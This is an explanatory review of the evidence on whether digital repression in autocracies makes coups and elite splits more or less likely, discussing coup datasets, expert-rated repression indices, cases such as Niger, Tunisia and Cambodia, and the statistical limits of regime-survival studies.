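# Does digital repression make coups and elite splits more or less likely? The empirical evidence

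## How autocrats lose power and what digital repression does

Digital repression is a government's use of digital tools to keep political control, including online monitoring, censorship, internet shutdowns, disinformation and arrests for online posts. Researchers usually judge these tools by their effect on protest. But an autocrat can also be removed by the ruling elite, meaning the officers, officials, party leaders and relatives whose support keeps the ruler in power. Because the elite can do this without popular protest, a government can become better at preventing protest and still be no safer from its own generals.

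Thousands of people protested in Cambodia after a fraudulent election in July 2013, and Hun Sen's government responded with force and a growing set of digital measures. It temporarily blocked Facebook, shut internet cafes in one province, set up a "Cyber War Team" to flag hostile posts and passed a law that gave it influence over telecommunications firms. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020), in *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, count 36 anti-government protests in 2014 and only one by 2017. The effect of the digital measures on that decline is hard to isolate because the government was also using violence. Protest counts also don't measure Hun Sen's standing with the army.

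General Abdourahamane Tchiani's junta took power in Niger in 2023 and dissolved the country's political parties in 2025, but it still faced an armed challenge from inside its own forces. On 29 August 2026 soldiers fought forces loyal to the junta across the capital, Niamey, for several hours before the government regained control. Salah Ben Hammou, a scholar of military coups, argues in allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) that a losing war against jihadist insurgents had caused discontent among junior officers and frontline troops. That explanation does not involve digital tools, so the case does not test their effect.

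### The ruler's two problems

In a 2012 book on authoritarian politics, the political scientist Milan Svolik argued that every autocrat has two problems: controlling the large majority excluded from power and sharing power with the elite. An autocrat governs through allies and would usually like to give them less. No independent court can enforce their bargain, so the allies' main protection is the threat to remove the ruler. That threat works only if the ruler believes it, but believing it also gives the ruler a reason to strike first.

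Talgatova (2026) writes in *Information Control in Autocracies*, a review of the research, that rulers need credible information about the elite's intentions to manage threats from it, and information about public grievances and support to manage threats from below. A government can gauge public anger from a sample of posts, but to judge whether the commander of the palace guard is loyal, it needs information about one person, who has every reason to hide any disloyalty. Tchiani, for example, commanded the Presidential Guard of the president he overthrew.

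Both problems also involve the army, since soldiers are a ruler's last defence against a crowd and the people best placed to remove the ruler.

### Coups, elite splits, purges and uprisings

Four kinds of event often run together in news reports, and the evidence makes sense only if they stay apart.

- A coup attempt is an illegal and overt attempt by people inside the state or military to remove the sitting ruler, whether or not it succeeds. Tchiani's overthrow of Niger's elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, in 2023 was a successful one.
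- An elite split is an open break within the ruling elite, such as a defection, a mutiny or a rival claim to power. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of the Wagner mercenary company, led a mutiny in Russia in 2023. State broadcasters, as Talgatova recounts, framed the mutineers as terrorists and traitors.
- A purge is the ruler's removal, arrest or killing of members of the ruling elite. Joseph Stalin had much of the Red Army's high command shot in 1937 and 1938.
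- A popular uprising is an attempt by large numbers of people outside the elite to force a ruler or regime out. Protesters brought down Zine El Abidine Ben Ali's regime in Tunisia in 2011.

An elite split may lead to a coup, in which insiders move against the ruler, to a purge, in which the ruler moves against insiders, or to neither. These events are not always easy to classify as they happen. ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026) called the fighting in Niamey a mutiny by young soldiers. The political scientists Powell and Thyne, who maintain a running list of coups worldwide, tentatively listed it as a coup attempt.

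Niger had also seen a smaller break the year before, when soldiers at a garrison in Termit mutinied over poor living conditions and short supplies. They detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate. According to allAfrica, this was a breach of the chain of command. A count of coups would leave the mutiny out because the soldiers were not trying to take the presidency.

### The forms of digital repression and whom they reach

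Frantz and colleagues define digital repression as the use of new technologies to repress citizens and maintain political control. Their definition mentions only citizens, although the same paper also describes the monitoring of regime insiders. In *How Authoritarianism Transforms*, Schlumberger, Edel and colleagues (2023) include both society and the elite among a dictator's "subjects". They classify digital tools by whether the dictator wants to know what these people do or plan, influence their behaviour, or influence their beliefs. This classification can help show whom each tool reaches.

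Censorship, filtering and shutdowns mainly affect citizens. China's "Great Firewall" filters content that the government considers harmful, and technology companies do part of the filtering. Russia cut mobile internet in parts of Moscow during the protests of summer 2019, and Iran shut down the internet across the country that November. Governments also use automated accounts to flood social media with misleading posts, which makes an opponent's message harder to find. All of these make it harder for large numbers of strangers to communicate, which a protest movement needs them to do. They should matter much less to a dozen officers who serve in the same garrison and can talk in person.

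Surveillance can reach both groups. Schlumberger and colleagues describe how governments can compel internet providers to hand over user records, trick people into typing their passwords into fake websites, or install probes on the national network that copy passing traffic to state servers, as Russia does in its SORM-3 programme. Spyware is the most intrusive method. Pegasus, a program sold by the Israeli company NSO Group, copies files from a phone, and programs of this type can switch on its camera and microphone without the owner noticing. The reported targets of Pegasus include political dissidents, but it would work just as well on a colonel's phone. Governments can also use disinformation against insiders. Schlumberger and colleagues mention defaming an army general, as well as an opposition group, so that nobody trusts what the general says.

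Few digital repression tools affect only the elite. The best-documented example comes from China, where censors often leave up posts about local corruption on Weibo, a service similar to Twitter. Frantz and colleagues, drawing on research by Qin, Strömberg and Wu, explain that this lets the central government monitor local officials' performance. Public complaints can expose a corrupt county official, but they are poor evidence of a general's loyalty, and county officials do not command the troops who could seize a capital.

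Digital tools change repression mainly by making surveillance cheaper. The East German secret police had about one spy for every 66 citizens, a figure that Frantz and colleagues cite to show why most dictatorships could never build anything like it. A regime had to recruit, train and arm thousands of people and keep them loyal. Software now does much of the sifting of text and images, and governments can buy it abroad. By 2020 the Chinese company Huawei had supplied surveillance technology to more than a dozen authoritarian regimes. A large secret police is also a body of armed insiders, so a ruler who needs fewer of them has fewer to fear, though the few who run the software may become more powerful as a result.

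### How autocracies ended, 1946 to 2017

Historically, coups were the greatest danger to autocrats. Frantz and colleagues used a dataset that records when and how autocratic regimes end. Of the 198 regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000, coups ended about a third and protests ended 16%. Between 2001 and 2017, coups ended about 9% of the regimes that fell and protests ended 23%, which tied protests with elections as the most common way for an autocracy to end. Many of those elections took place during mass protest campaigns or in response to them, so the 23% may understate the role of protest.

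These figures are shares of the regimes that fell. A regime's yearly risk of falling to a coup also depends on how often regimes fall. Democracy Digest, summarising an article by the same three authors, reports that the typical dictatorship lasted around ten years between 1946 and 2000 and nearly 25 years after that. If regimes were falling less often, the yearly risk of losing power to a coup dropped even more than the share of regimes that fell to coups.

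However, these figures count only the end of regimes, meaning the end of a ruling group's hold on power. They exclude leader-reshuffling coups, which replace the ruler with someone else from the same group, as well as failed coups and coups against elected governments. The fall from a third to 9% is therefore strong evidence that coups became a less common way for autocracies to end, but weaker evidence that rulers had less to fear from the people around them.

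Frantz and colleagues cite this shift as their reason for studying protest, and they conclude that protests had become the primary threat to contemporary autocrats. During the 2011 uprisings, social media helped protesters bring down long-standing rulers in Egypt, Libya, Tunisia and Yemen, and governments elsewhere began adapting the same technology to defend themselves. Protests also happen far more often than regimes collapse, which gives statistical studies much more data. Between 2000 and 2017, 60% of dictatorships faced at least one anti-government protest of 50 people or more, and Iran and Zimbabwe faced protests every year. Research on digital repression therefore focused on protests, while coups, which were rarer and less prominent, got much less attention.

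### The return of coups since 2020

The exit figures stop in 2017, a few years before coups became frequent again. Noon Post, citing Powell and Thyne's data, reports an average of about one successful coup a year worldwide in the decade before 2021. In 2021 there were five, four in Africa and one in Myanmar.

Most coups in the new wave have been in Africa. *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) uses the same dataset and counts eleven successful coups on the continent from 2020 to 2025. The first was in Mali in August 2020. Index on Censorship lists the next eight: Chad, Mali, Guinea and Sudan in 2021, Burkina Faso twice in 2022, and Niger and Gabon in 2023. The last two were in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau in 2025. Five other attempts failed between 2021 and 2023, in Niger, Sudan (twice), Guinea-Bissau and São Tomé and Príncipe. Another failed in Benin in 2025.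 UNDP (2026), the United Nations' development agency, examines it alongside that year's coups in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau.

As of mid-November 2026, the latest entry in the dataset was the attempt in Niger on 29 August. Powell and Thyne have warned of substantial revisions, so the totals may change. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) gives more than 490 failed and successful coups worldwide since 1950. Yekple and Mitkov count 223 of them in Africa, of which 111 succeeded and 112 failed. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 events since 1945, but 281 of those are conspiracies that never became attempts.

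The new wave only partly reverses the older trend. Some of these coups removed elected leaders, as in Niger in 2023, so they were not exits from autocracy. Others toppled long-standing autocracies, as in Gabon, where soldiers ended 56 years of rule by the Bongo family. The wave has also produced new military autocracies. Yekple and Mitkov found that none of the eleven coups had led to a return to civilian rule by early 2026. In November, Guinea-Bissau's junta postponed elections until 2028, according to ABC News' *Guinea-Bissau's military junta postpones elections until 2028* (2026). Officers who took power this way have shown their own subordinates how to do it. A ruler in 2026 has more reason to ask how digital repression affects the risk of coups than the figures up to 2017 suggest.

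### The question in testable form

All else equal, does more digital repression or more capable AI change the chance that, in a given autocracy and year, insiders attempt a coup, an attempt succeeds, or the ruling elite openly splits?

These three outcomes may move differently. The yearly chance of losing power to a coup is roughly the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. About half of Africa's coup attempts since 1950 have succeeded. Suppose, for illustration, that a ruler faces a 4% chance of an attempt each year and that half of attempts succeed, so the chance of overthrow is 2%. Better surveillance then halves the chance of an attempt, to 2%. If the plotters who still go ahead are the ones who hide best, perhaps three quarters of them succeed, and the chance of overthrow falls only to 1.5%. If all of them succeed, the chance of overthrow is still 2%, although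 a study that counted attempts would show a large improvement.

Digital repression could affect elite splits differently from coup attempts. An official who knows that the security service reads every message may flee abroad instead of plotting, which would mean fewer coup attempts and more defections. Or fear may deter officials from doing either, and both may fall. When surveillance uncovers a plot early, the arrests that follow are recorded as a purge, not as a coup attempt.

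Holding other things equal is difficult. Niger's junta was losing a war, which could have turned its soldiers against it even without digital repression. Rulers who expect trouble may also buy more surveillance, so the most heavily monitored elites may already have been the most dangerous. A simple comparison between countries would then make surveillance look harmful to rulers even if it protected them.

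More repression and more capable AI are also separate changes. A government can block more websites with the tools it already has, or use better software to learn far more from the calls and messages it already intercepts.

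## How digital repression and coups are counted

A study of digital repression and coups needs a score for the government's digital repression and a count of coup attempts for every country-year (one country observed for one year). Governments hide much of their surveillance and plotters hide their plans, so both numbers depend on what outsiders could find out and on the rules coders applied.

### Expert ratings

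Most cross-national research on digital repression relies on the Digital Society Project, a yearly survey of country experts. The project works through V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg that measures democracy. *Digital Society Survey Codebook* (2026), by Mechkova, Pemstein and colleagues, who run the project, describes the experts as typically scholars or professionals, and usually citizens or residents of the country they rate. Their ratings cover every year from 2000 to 2025. Hivos' *Guidebook on Monitoring Sources for P6* (2026) says the ratings cover 179 countries and recommends them more for studying the past than for following events as they happen.

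Experts answer each question on a scale with a written description for every step. On government disinformation, for example, 0 means the government spreads false information on all key political issues, and 4 means it never or almost never does. The project aims for at least five experts per question, country and year. Some experts are stricter than others, so a statistical model estimates how each one uses the scale and how reliable each one is before combining their answers. The resulting score usually lies between −5 and 5, where 0 is roughly the average for all countries and years. Each score has a range with a 68% chance of containing the true value.

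These ranges matter because a small change from one year to the next may be noise. Scores also shift a little between releases as experts join and leave. Mechkova and colleagues strongly advise against using any score based on three or fewer experts, which is most common in countries with small populations. Random error in the ratings usually pulls an estimated effect towards zero, so a study could miss a real effect on coups.

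### The repression and capacity indices

Frantz and colleagues built their index of digital repression from six of the survey's questions:

- how far the government censors political posts on social media
- how comprehensively it monitors political content there
- how often it shuts down social media platforms
- how widely people use platforms that the government controls
- how often it blocks websites that carry political information
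- how often it shuts down domestic access to the internet

They put the six answers on a common scale and combined them into one score. Their Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers move together, was 0.943 out of a possible 1. For answers on a common scale, the formula is α = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r), where k is the number of questions and r is the average correlation between pairs of them. With six questions, an alpha of 0.943 implies an average correlation of about 0.73.

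A separate index measures what the government could do. It combines four questions about whether the government has the technical means to shut down the internet, the technical means to filter it, enough staff and resources to regulate online content, and the skills to limit harm from cyberattacks. Its alpha is 0.818, which implies an average correlation of about 0.53 between the answers.

The repression and capacity scores correlate at only 0.42. Eritrea and Tajikistan, for example, repress more than their capacity would suggest, because switching off a network takes little skill. A study of AI would need to distinguish repression from capacity, but none of the four capacity questions is about AI, and the one on cyberattacks concerns defence, not spying.

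A high alpha is also weak evidence of accuracy. Experts answer all six questions in the same survey, so a general impression that a government is repressive could raise all their answers together. Frantz and colleagues checked their index against two outside counts of internet shutdowns and the OpenNet Initiative's rating of political filtering in selected countries. The correlations were between 0.17 and 0.25. Even the survey's question on internet shutdowns correlated at no more than 0.27 with either count.

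Part of the mismatch comes from geography. A count of shutdowns includes every local one, such as the many in Indian Kashmir, whereas the experts judge the country as a whole and probably give most weight to the capital and other main cities. That focus may be an advantage for research on coups, since seizing power usually requires seizing the capital. But the correlation between the two shutdown counts was only 0.24, so there is no firm benchmark for testing the experts' judgments.

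Another limitation of the index is that scores in many autocracies barely changed between 2000 and 2017. Researchers can use those regimes to compare heavy repressors with light ones, but can learn very little from them about what happens when a government starts to repress more.

### Records of shutdowns and surveillance equipment

Researchers who distrust expert opinion can count things that leave a public trace. Shutdowns are the easiest to count because users notice them at once. Frantz and colleagues used two datasets, one of which, by Philip Howard and co-authors, covers 1985 to 2011. That is a longer period than the expert ratings cover, but it leaves out the years when most governments built up their digital tools. A shutdown count also doesn't measure surveillance. A government that reads everybody's messages may never need to cut the connection, and its count would then be zero.

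In *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*, Steven Feldstein (2022) of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, used public sources to identify which of 179 countries had acquired AI tools for watching public spaces and social media. At least 97 had. Facial recognition was the most common, in 78 countries, followed by "smart policing" in 69, "smart city" or "safe city" platforms in 64 and social media surveillance in 38. The index also names the companies that supplied each country.

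The index's sources run from 2012 to 2022, but most date from 2017 or later. It was last updated in March 2022, so it predates nearly all of the recent progress in AI. It is more reliable for showing which countries had the technology by 2022 than for tracking changes from year to year, because a gap in the early years may only mean that journalists had not yet written about a system. Feldstein also did not separate lawful from abusive uses, so a democracy that uses facial recognition at a football stadium and a dictatorship that uses it to find dissidents can both appear as adopters.

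Procurement and transfer records show which company supplied what to which government, and often when. Their main advantage is the date, which lets researchers compare the same country before and after the equipment arrived, as some have done with transfers from Huawei. Their coverage depends on the supplier, and secret purchases are missing. Contracts also rarely show who uses the system. The same software could go to traffic police or to the military intelligence officers who watch the army for signs of a coup, and researchers studying coups would need to know which.

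### What the measures miss about the elite

None of the six questions in the repression index is about monitoring the ruling elite. The closest is the one on social media monitoring, because Mechkova and colleagues define social media to include private messaging services such as Signal and WhatsApp. An expert could in principle count surveillance of generals' messages. But the question is about how comprehensively a government monitors political content, so a government that watched 200 senior officers around the clock and ignored everyone else would deserve a low score.

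The survey's definitions exclude other things that matter to insiders. Its definition of the internet leaves out traditional voice telephone, so tapping an officer's ordinary calls does not count. Censorship of military or intelligence secrets does not count either, unless the government uses secrecy as a pretext for political censorship. The survey includes a question about elites' use of social media to organise offline action, but it does not measure whether the ruler is watching them.

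Feldstein's index has the same problem because it covers only public surveillance, and officers are more likely to conspire indoors than in view of street cameras. The wider literature has this gap too. In *Digital Authoritarianism*, Gohdes, Koh and Schumann (2025) reviewed the research and listed whom governments target: the general population, foreign populations, opposition and marginalised groups, and people whom governments see as threats. Disloyal officials could fall into the last group, but the list does not name the ruling elite.

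Spying on insiders is also the kind of repression that governments have most reason to hide. *Revealed and Concealed Repression* (Titova, Canen and colleagues, 2025) models a government that decides both whether to repress activists and whether to conceal it. When concealment becomes easier, the government hides more of its repression and finds repression more attractive overall. Visible repression can then fall while total repression rises. In data from Brazil's truth commission, revealed and concealed repression moved in opposite directions under the military regime. Titova and colleagues estimated that total repression in Russia stayed close to its maximum from 2020 to 2025, although visible repression increased.

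Their model is about activists, but the problem is likely to be worse for elites. If a government stopped shutting down the internet and instead bought spyware to monitor its officers' phones, experts might well lower its score in the same years that it watched its insiders more closely. A study using the score would then get the effect of elite surveillance backwards.

### One takeover in four coup datasets

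On 7 November 1987, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, a general serving as Tunisia's prime minister, had doctors declare President Habib Bourguiba unfit to rule and took his place. The ruling party stayed in power. Each dataset's coding rules determine whether it includes this event and under what category.

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, merged 14 earlier lists into 2,141 possible events and checked the doubtful ones against news archives. They count an attempt as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, so the Soviet officials who removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed. They include coups by civilians inside the government, arguing that counting only coups by the military would favour successful cases, since some attempts fail because the army refuses to join, as in Senegal in 1962. They excluded rebel offensives,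 popular protests, foreign invasions and rulers' own power grabs, which left 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded.

*The Varieties of Coups D'état* (Chin, Carter and Wright 2021) presents Colpus, a dataset that also records what the plotters wanted. It separates leader-reshuffling coups from regime-change coups, which replace the ruling group as well as the ruler. Poverty is one of the best-established predictors of coups, yet Chin and colleagues found that it predicts only regime-change coups. Digital repression could also affect only one type, or make one more likely and the other less likely, and a study that combined them might find no effect.

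*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) presents the Autocratic Regimes Data Set, which records the start and end of the 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. Frantz and colleagues later extended the data to 2017. A change of ruler within the leadership group does not count as the end of a regime, so the data show a single regime in Tunisia from 1956 to 2011 despite Ben Ali's takeover. They also show no end to the regime that began in Zimbabwe in 1980, although the army forced out Robert Mugabe in November 2017.

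The Cline Center's list of coups is the broadest. It includes both conspiracies and attempts, and the perpetrators can include rebels, as well as rulers who seize extra powers.

| Dataset | Years | A general replaces the president and the ruling group stays | Police arrest plotters before they act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 1950 to the present | Successful coup | Not counted |
| Colpus (Chin and colleagues) | Since the Second World War | Leader-reshuffling coup | Not counted |
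| Cline Center | 1945 to early 2026 | Realised coup | Conspiracy |
| Autocratic Regimes Data Set (Geddes and colleagues) | 1946 to 2010, extended to 2017 | No regime collapse | No regime collapse |

Cases like Tunisia's are common. The coding appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* (2017) applies the regime data to Powell and Thyne's list and finds 78 successful coups against autocrats between 1970 and 2006. Of these, 40 were reshuffling coups, including Ben Ali's, and 38 changed the regime. A study that measured only regime collapse would miss about half of the successful coups and every failed one.

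Failed attempts are harder to classify because coders have to guess what the plotters would have done with power. According to the appendix, the coders recorded whether the plotters were junior officers, relatives of the ruler, members of the ruler's ethnic group or outsiders to the elite, and then read accounts of their motives. In April 1970 three Haitian Coast Guard ships shelled François Duvalier's palace. The coders classified this as attempted regime change, partly because Duvalier had sidelined the Coast Guard and its officers would probably have excluded his family from power. In 1989 four Haitian officers kidnapped the country's military ruler, Prosper Avril, and offered the presidency to another general. The coders classified this as an attempted reshuffle. Other researchers could reasonably disagree with some of these judgments.

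Coders can disagree about whether a leader's death in office counts as a coup. Powell and Thyne cite the killing of Rwanda's president, Juvénal Habyarimana, in April 1994 as an example of an assassination from outside the government, which they don't count as a coup. But the appendix lists his fall among the reshuffling coups.

### Ratings that change after the ruler falls

Among the autocracies in the data, only North Korea and Turkmenistan had higher average digital repression scores than Ben Ali's regime in Tunisia. After he fled in January 2011, the new authorities relaxed control of the internet, so experts gave the country a much lower repression rating for 2011 than for 2010. Matching the 2011 rating to the 2011 collapse would wrongly count his regime as one with little digital repression, making digital repression look more protective than it is.

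Frantz and colleagues compared each year's outcome with the previous year's repression score. They therefore match the collapse of Ben Ali's regime in Tunisia with the country's score for 2010, when he was still in power.

Coups can produce the opposite error. When Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021, it cut internet access the same day and kept restricting it for months. That year's rating covers eleven months of junta rule, so a same-year comparison would make heavy digital repression seem to have preceded the coup. Reshuffling coups should cause less of either error, since a new ruler from the same group has less reason to change how the state treats the internet.

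The lagged score misses repression that begins and takes effect within the same year. If a government buys spyware in March and uses it to break up a conspiracy in June, the previous year's score does not reflect the purchase. The lag also does not remove hindsight. The project released its first data in 2019, so the experts who rated 2005 or 2010 already knew which regimes had survived. If they remembered the survivors as more firmly in control, their ratings would again exaggerate how much digital repression protects regimes.

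### Plots that nobody records and plots that rulers invent

In October 2000 Haiti's government said it had foiled a coup plot and arrested eight senior police officers. Powell and Thyne left the case out because nobody had visibly tried to take power. They excluded 167 candidate events for this reason. They argue that plots often go unreported, and that governments have an incentive to invent or exaggerate them to justify repression. They also require that an attempt was known at the time and did not first surface as an accusation in a trial.

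Unrecorded plots and invented plots distort the data in opposite directions. Real plots and small failed attempts are most likely to go unrecorded where the government controls the news, which is also where digital repression tends to be high, so the most repressive regimes look safer than they are. A ruler who invents a conspiracy before a purge makes the regime look less safe than it is, because the fake plot adds to the count of threats. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* flags an attempt as possibly staged if the only evidence comes from the ruler and opponents accuse the ruler of orchestrating it. Researchers can then run their analysis with and without those cases.

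Powell and Thyne tested for gaps in news coverage by looking at events that another scholar had listed but that they could not confirm. They found somewhat more of these in regions with few Western reporters, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. That is reassuring about events that at least one scholar had heard of, but the test cannot detect an attempt that no one outside the country learned about.

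Revisions to the Cline Center's list suggest that it still misses some failed coups and conspiracies. Between the version that ended in 2023 and the one that runs to early 2026, the number of successful coups rose from 443 to 472 (7%), failed attempts from 352 to 408 (16%) and conspiracies from 205 to 281 (37%). The two additional years of events explain only part of these increases. The Cline Center (2020) released version 2 of the dataset in November 2020, and the change log for that version shows that a single update in January 2025 added 94 events. An earlier update reclassified a Brazilian case from an attempt to a conspiracy. Successful coups are hard to overlook, so studies that use only successes have the most complete data but the fewest cases.

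### Plots that surveillance stops

Suppose insiders start ten plots over some period and the police uncover four, so six become coup attempts. The government then buys better surveillance and uncovers eight of the next ten. Recorded attempts fall from six to two, although insiders are plotting as much as before.

In this example, a study that found fewer coup attempts would be right to conclude that the ruler was safer, but wrong to conclude that the elite had become more loyal. Attempts could return to their old level at once if the surveillance broke down or the officers who ran it joined a conspiracy. Titova and colleagues describe a similar problem with counts of repression, which record no incident when the threat of repression keeps activists at home. Surveillance could likewise deter officers from plotting at all. Powell and Thyne's data do not distinguish deterrence from early arrest,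 because both leave a year with no attempt.

Conspiracy counts help somewhat. In the example, they would double from four to eight as attempts fell, whereas deterrence would reduce both conspiracies and attempts. But recorded conspiracies would also rise if a ruler invented plots, and plots would go unrecorded if a ruler arrested the plotters quietly. Data on purges could help identify some of these unrecorded plots, although rulers also purge officers who never plotted.

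## Digital repression and the survival of regimes and leaders

Cross-national studies usually measure survival in power by whether the regime collapsed or whether the ruler stayed in office. A coup can end a regime or a ruler's tenure, but so can an election or an uprising. Because the data include very few coups, these studies provide little evidence about coups specifically.

### Regime collapse from 2001 to 2017

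Frantz and colleagues tested whether autocracies that used more digital repression in one year were less likely to collapse in the next. Their sample covers 2001 to 2017 and contains 41 regime collapses, a risk of about 3.8% a year. They did not count regimes toppled by foreign invasion, such as Saddam Hussein's in Iraq in 2003.

Other things might keep a regime in power, so the full models adjust for the government's digital capacity, citizens' online activity, income per person, the regime's age and trends over time. They also adjust for whether a high-ranking officer led the regime and whether it rested on a party that existed before it took power. These models cover 35 collapses in 929 regime-years (a regime-year is one regime observed for one year).

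Their pooled estimate compares regimes with each other and with themselves over time. A score one unit higher on the repression index was associated with a yearly risk of collapse about 1.3 percentage points lower. One unit is a large difference, since the average dictatorship scored only 1.3 units above the average democracy. If the estimate is right, the benefit to the regime is also large. Cutting the yearly risk from 3.8% to 2.5% lowers the chance of collapse over ten years from 32% to 22%.

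But the result depends on the statistical method. Frantz and colleagues preferred kernel least squares, a machine-learning method that can fit curved relationships and combinations of factors. They also used probit, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes.

| Model | Comparison | Estimate for digital repression | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel least squares | Pooled | −0.012 | 0.006 |
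| Probit | Pooled | −0.169 | 0.159 |
| Probit with random intercepts | Pooled, allowing each regime its own baseline | −0.214 | 0.238 |
| Kernel least squares with regime averages | Within regimes | −0.004 | 0.004 |
| Probit with regime averages | Within regimes | +0.769 | 0.815 |

The kernel estimates are changes in the yearly probability of collapse, so −0.012 means a fall of 1.2 percentage points. The probit estimates are on a different scale, so only their signs and their size relative to the standard error can be compared with the kernel results. An estimate generally has to be about twice its standard error to count as statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it. Only the pooled kernel estimate reaches that level, and only barely. The paper marks it as significant in the results table but describes it as insignificant in the text. A pooled linear model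 gave no significant result.

For a regime with the average 3.8% risk of collapse, the probit estimate implies that one more unit of digital repression would lower the risk to about 2.6%. But this estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2% to 5.1%, so the data are consistent with that increase cutting the risk by two thirds or raising it by a third.

Digital capacity predicted survival more consistently than digital repression did. One more unit of capacity was associated with a yearly risk 2 percentage points lower in the pooled kernel model and 0.9 points lower in the within-regime version, and both results were significant. Capacity is also the measure closer to AI. But it may predict survival because it reflects a generally competent state, since a government with enough skilled staff and resources to score highly probably also collects its taxes and pays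 its soldiers on time.

### Why the pooled and within-regime estimates differ

The within-regime estimate measures whether a government's risk of collapse falls when it represses more than it usually does. Frantz and colleagues found a decrease of about 0.4 percentage points per unit of repression, which they could not distinguish from zero.

Suppose regime A scores 2 on digital repression and has a 1% yearly risk of collapse, while B scores 0 and has a 5% risk. In a pooled comparison, each additional unit of repression is associated with a risk 2 percentage points lower. But suppose A is safer only because it has a disciplined ruling party, which is also good at censorship. If B raises its score to 1, its risk stays at 5%, so the within-regime estimate is zero. Adjusting for party support reduces this problem, but a yes-or-no indicator of whether a regime has a party does not measure how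 disciplined the party is.

The gap between the two estimates is therefore a reason to doubt that the pooled estimate shows cause and effect, but it doesn't show that digital repression has no effect. The 95% confidence interval around the within-regime kernel estimate runs from roughly 1.2 points lower to 0.4 points higher, so it includes an effect almost as large as the pooled one.

The within-regime comparison also uses only the 18.5% of variation in the repression index that comes from changes within regimes. Random disagreement between experts probably makes up a larger share of those small changes than of the large differences between countries. A slow effect would be hard to detect too. If ten years of surveillance gradually discourage people from organising, the regime's risk might not change much in the year after the government buys new equipment.

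The within-regime estimate may also be biased because rulers repress more when they expect trouble. Su (2025), in *When Do Nondemocracies Legalize Online Information Control?*, argues that autocracies adopt restrictive internet laws as preventive repression, to deter the opposition from coordinating and to encourage people to censor themselves. If trouble raised a regime's risk from 4% to 8% and a policy then reduced it to 5%, the policy could look harmful because the risk was still higher than before the trouble began. Using the previous year's score doesn't solve this, since a government can see a threat coming more than a year ahead.

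This bias could affect estimates for coups differently. Su's argument is about threats from the population, and a ruler who tightens internet laws before an election may have no particular reason to fear the army. Coup estimates would have the same bias only if popular unrest and military discontent tended to rise together, or if rulers also bought digital tools because they distrusted their officers.

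Frantz and colleagues concluded that there were too few collapses to find a consistent pattern. They suggested that the pooled probit estimate would become significant if the sample were twice as large and the pattern held. That is too optimistic. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so doubling the sample would reduce the standard error by only about 30%. The estimate would need roughly three and a half times as much data to become significant.

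### The claim that digital autocracies last longer

Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Wright made a much stronger claim in *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*, published in the magazine Foreign Affairs in February 2020, a month before their working paper. The article describes digital autocracies as "far more durable" than both earlier autocracies and contemporary ones that use less technology. The working paper's abstract calls the link with durability relatively small and statistically insignificant.

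The essay compares averages across contemporary autocracies. Of 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year, 37 collapsed between 2000 and 2017, and the survivors had significantly higher digital repression scores. But the survivors also had higher digital capacity, and a comparison of averages cannot separate the two. The same pattern weakened once the researchers adjusted for other differences, and it nearly disappeared when they compared each regime with itself over time.

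The comparison with earlier autocracies is weaker still. It relies on the fact that the typical dictatorship since 2000 has been in power longer, and Democracy Digest repeated it without the working paper's caveats. A regime that took power in 2000 could have ruled for at most 17 years by 2017, so a typical figure of nearly 25 years must describe mostly regimes that were in power before digital repression became common. These regimes may have used digital tools to stay in power, but they had also survived the end of the Cold War and many other dangers without them.

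### Four coups

Kendall-Taylor and colleagues count 44 authoritarian regimes that fell between 2000 and 2017. Elections ended 19 of them, protests ten, and coups about four (9%). The working paper was therefore wrong to report a tie between elections and protests.

Four cases cannot show whether digital repression affects coups. Suppose a researcher divides the sample into two equal halves, one with high digital repression and one with low. If repression makes no difference, each coup is equally likely to fall in either half, as in a coin toss. The most lopsided result possible is for all four to fall in the same half, and the probability of that is

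2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125.

This is the two-sided p-value, the chance of a result at least this lopsided in either direction if repression has no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The result here would not be significant even if every coup had happened under low digital repression, or every one under high. Five coups, all on the same side, would give a p-value of 0.0625, so at least six would be needed.

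Even a large real effect would probably not produce the lopsided result. If high digital repression halved the risk of a coup, each coup would have a two-in-three chance of coming from the low-repression half, and all four would come from that half only about 20% of the time. Adjusting for wealth, military rule and the regime's age would make the effect even harder to detect, since several estimates would then depend on the same four coups.

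The overall result for regime collapse doesn't show whether digital repression affects coups. If about 9% of collapses were coups, a regime's yearly risk of ending in a coup was about 0.34%. If digital repression doubled or eliminated that risk, the total yearly risk of collapse would change by only about a third of a percentage point, well within the statistical uncertainty around the pooled estimate.

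Most of the collapses also led to democracy, which is not what usually follows a coup. Frantz and colleagues classify 26 of the 35 collapses in the detailed models as transitions to democracy. The other nine led to a new autocracy, as after Guinea's coup in 2008, or to a failed state, as in Libya in 2011. When they studied only the transitions to democracy, higher digital repression was again associated with a lower risk, but none of the results was statistically significant. If the pooled estimate reflects a real effect, it is mainly on elections and protests.

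### Disinformation and how long rulers last

A ruler's time in office is a better measure of threats from insiders than regime survival, because it also reflects coups that replace the ruler but keep the regime. In *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses*, Yoo and Moon (2025) studied 81 authoritarian countries from 2000 to 2014 and found that rulers were more likely to stay in office where their regimes used digital disinformation more actively. They argue that earlier research focused on the public, although insiders oust most authoritarian leaders.

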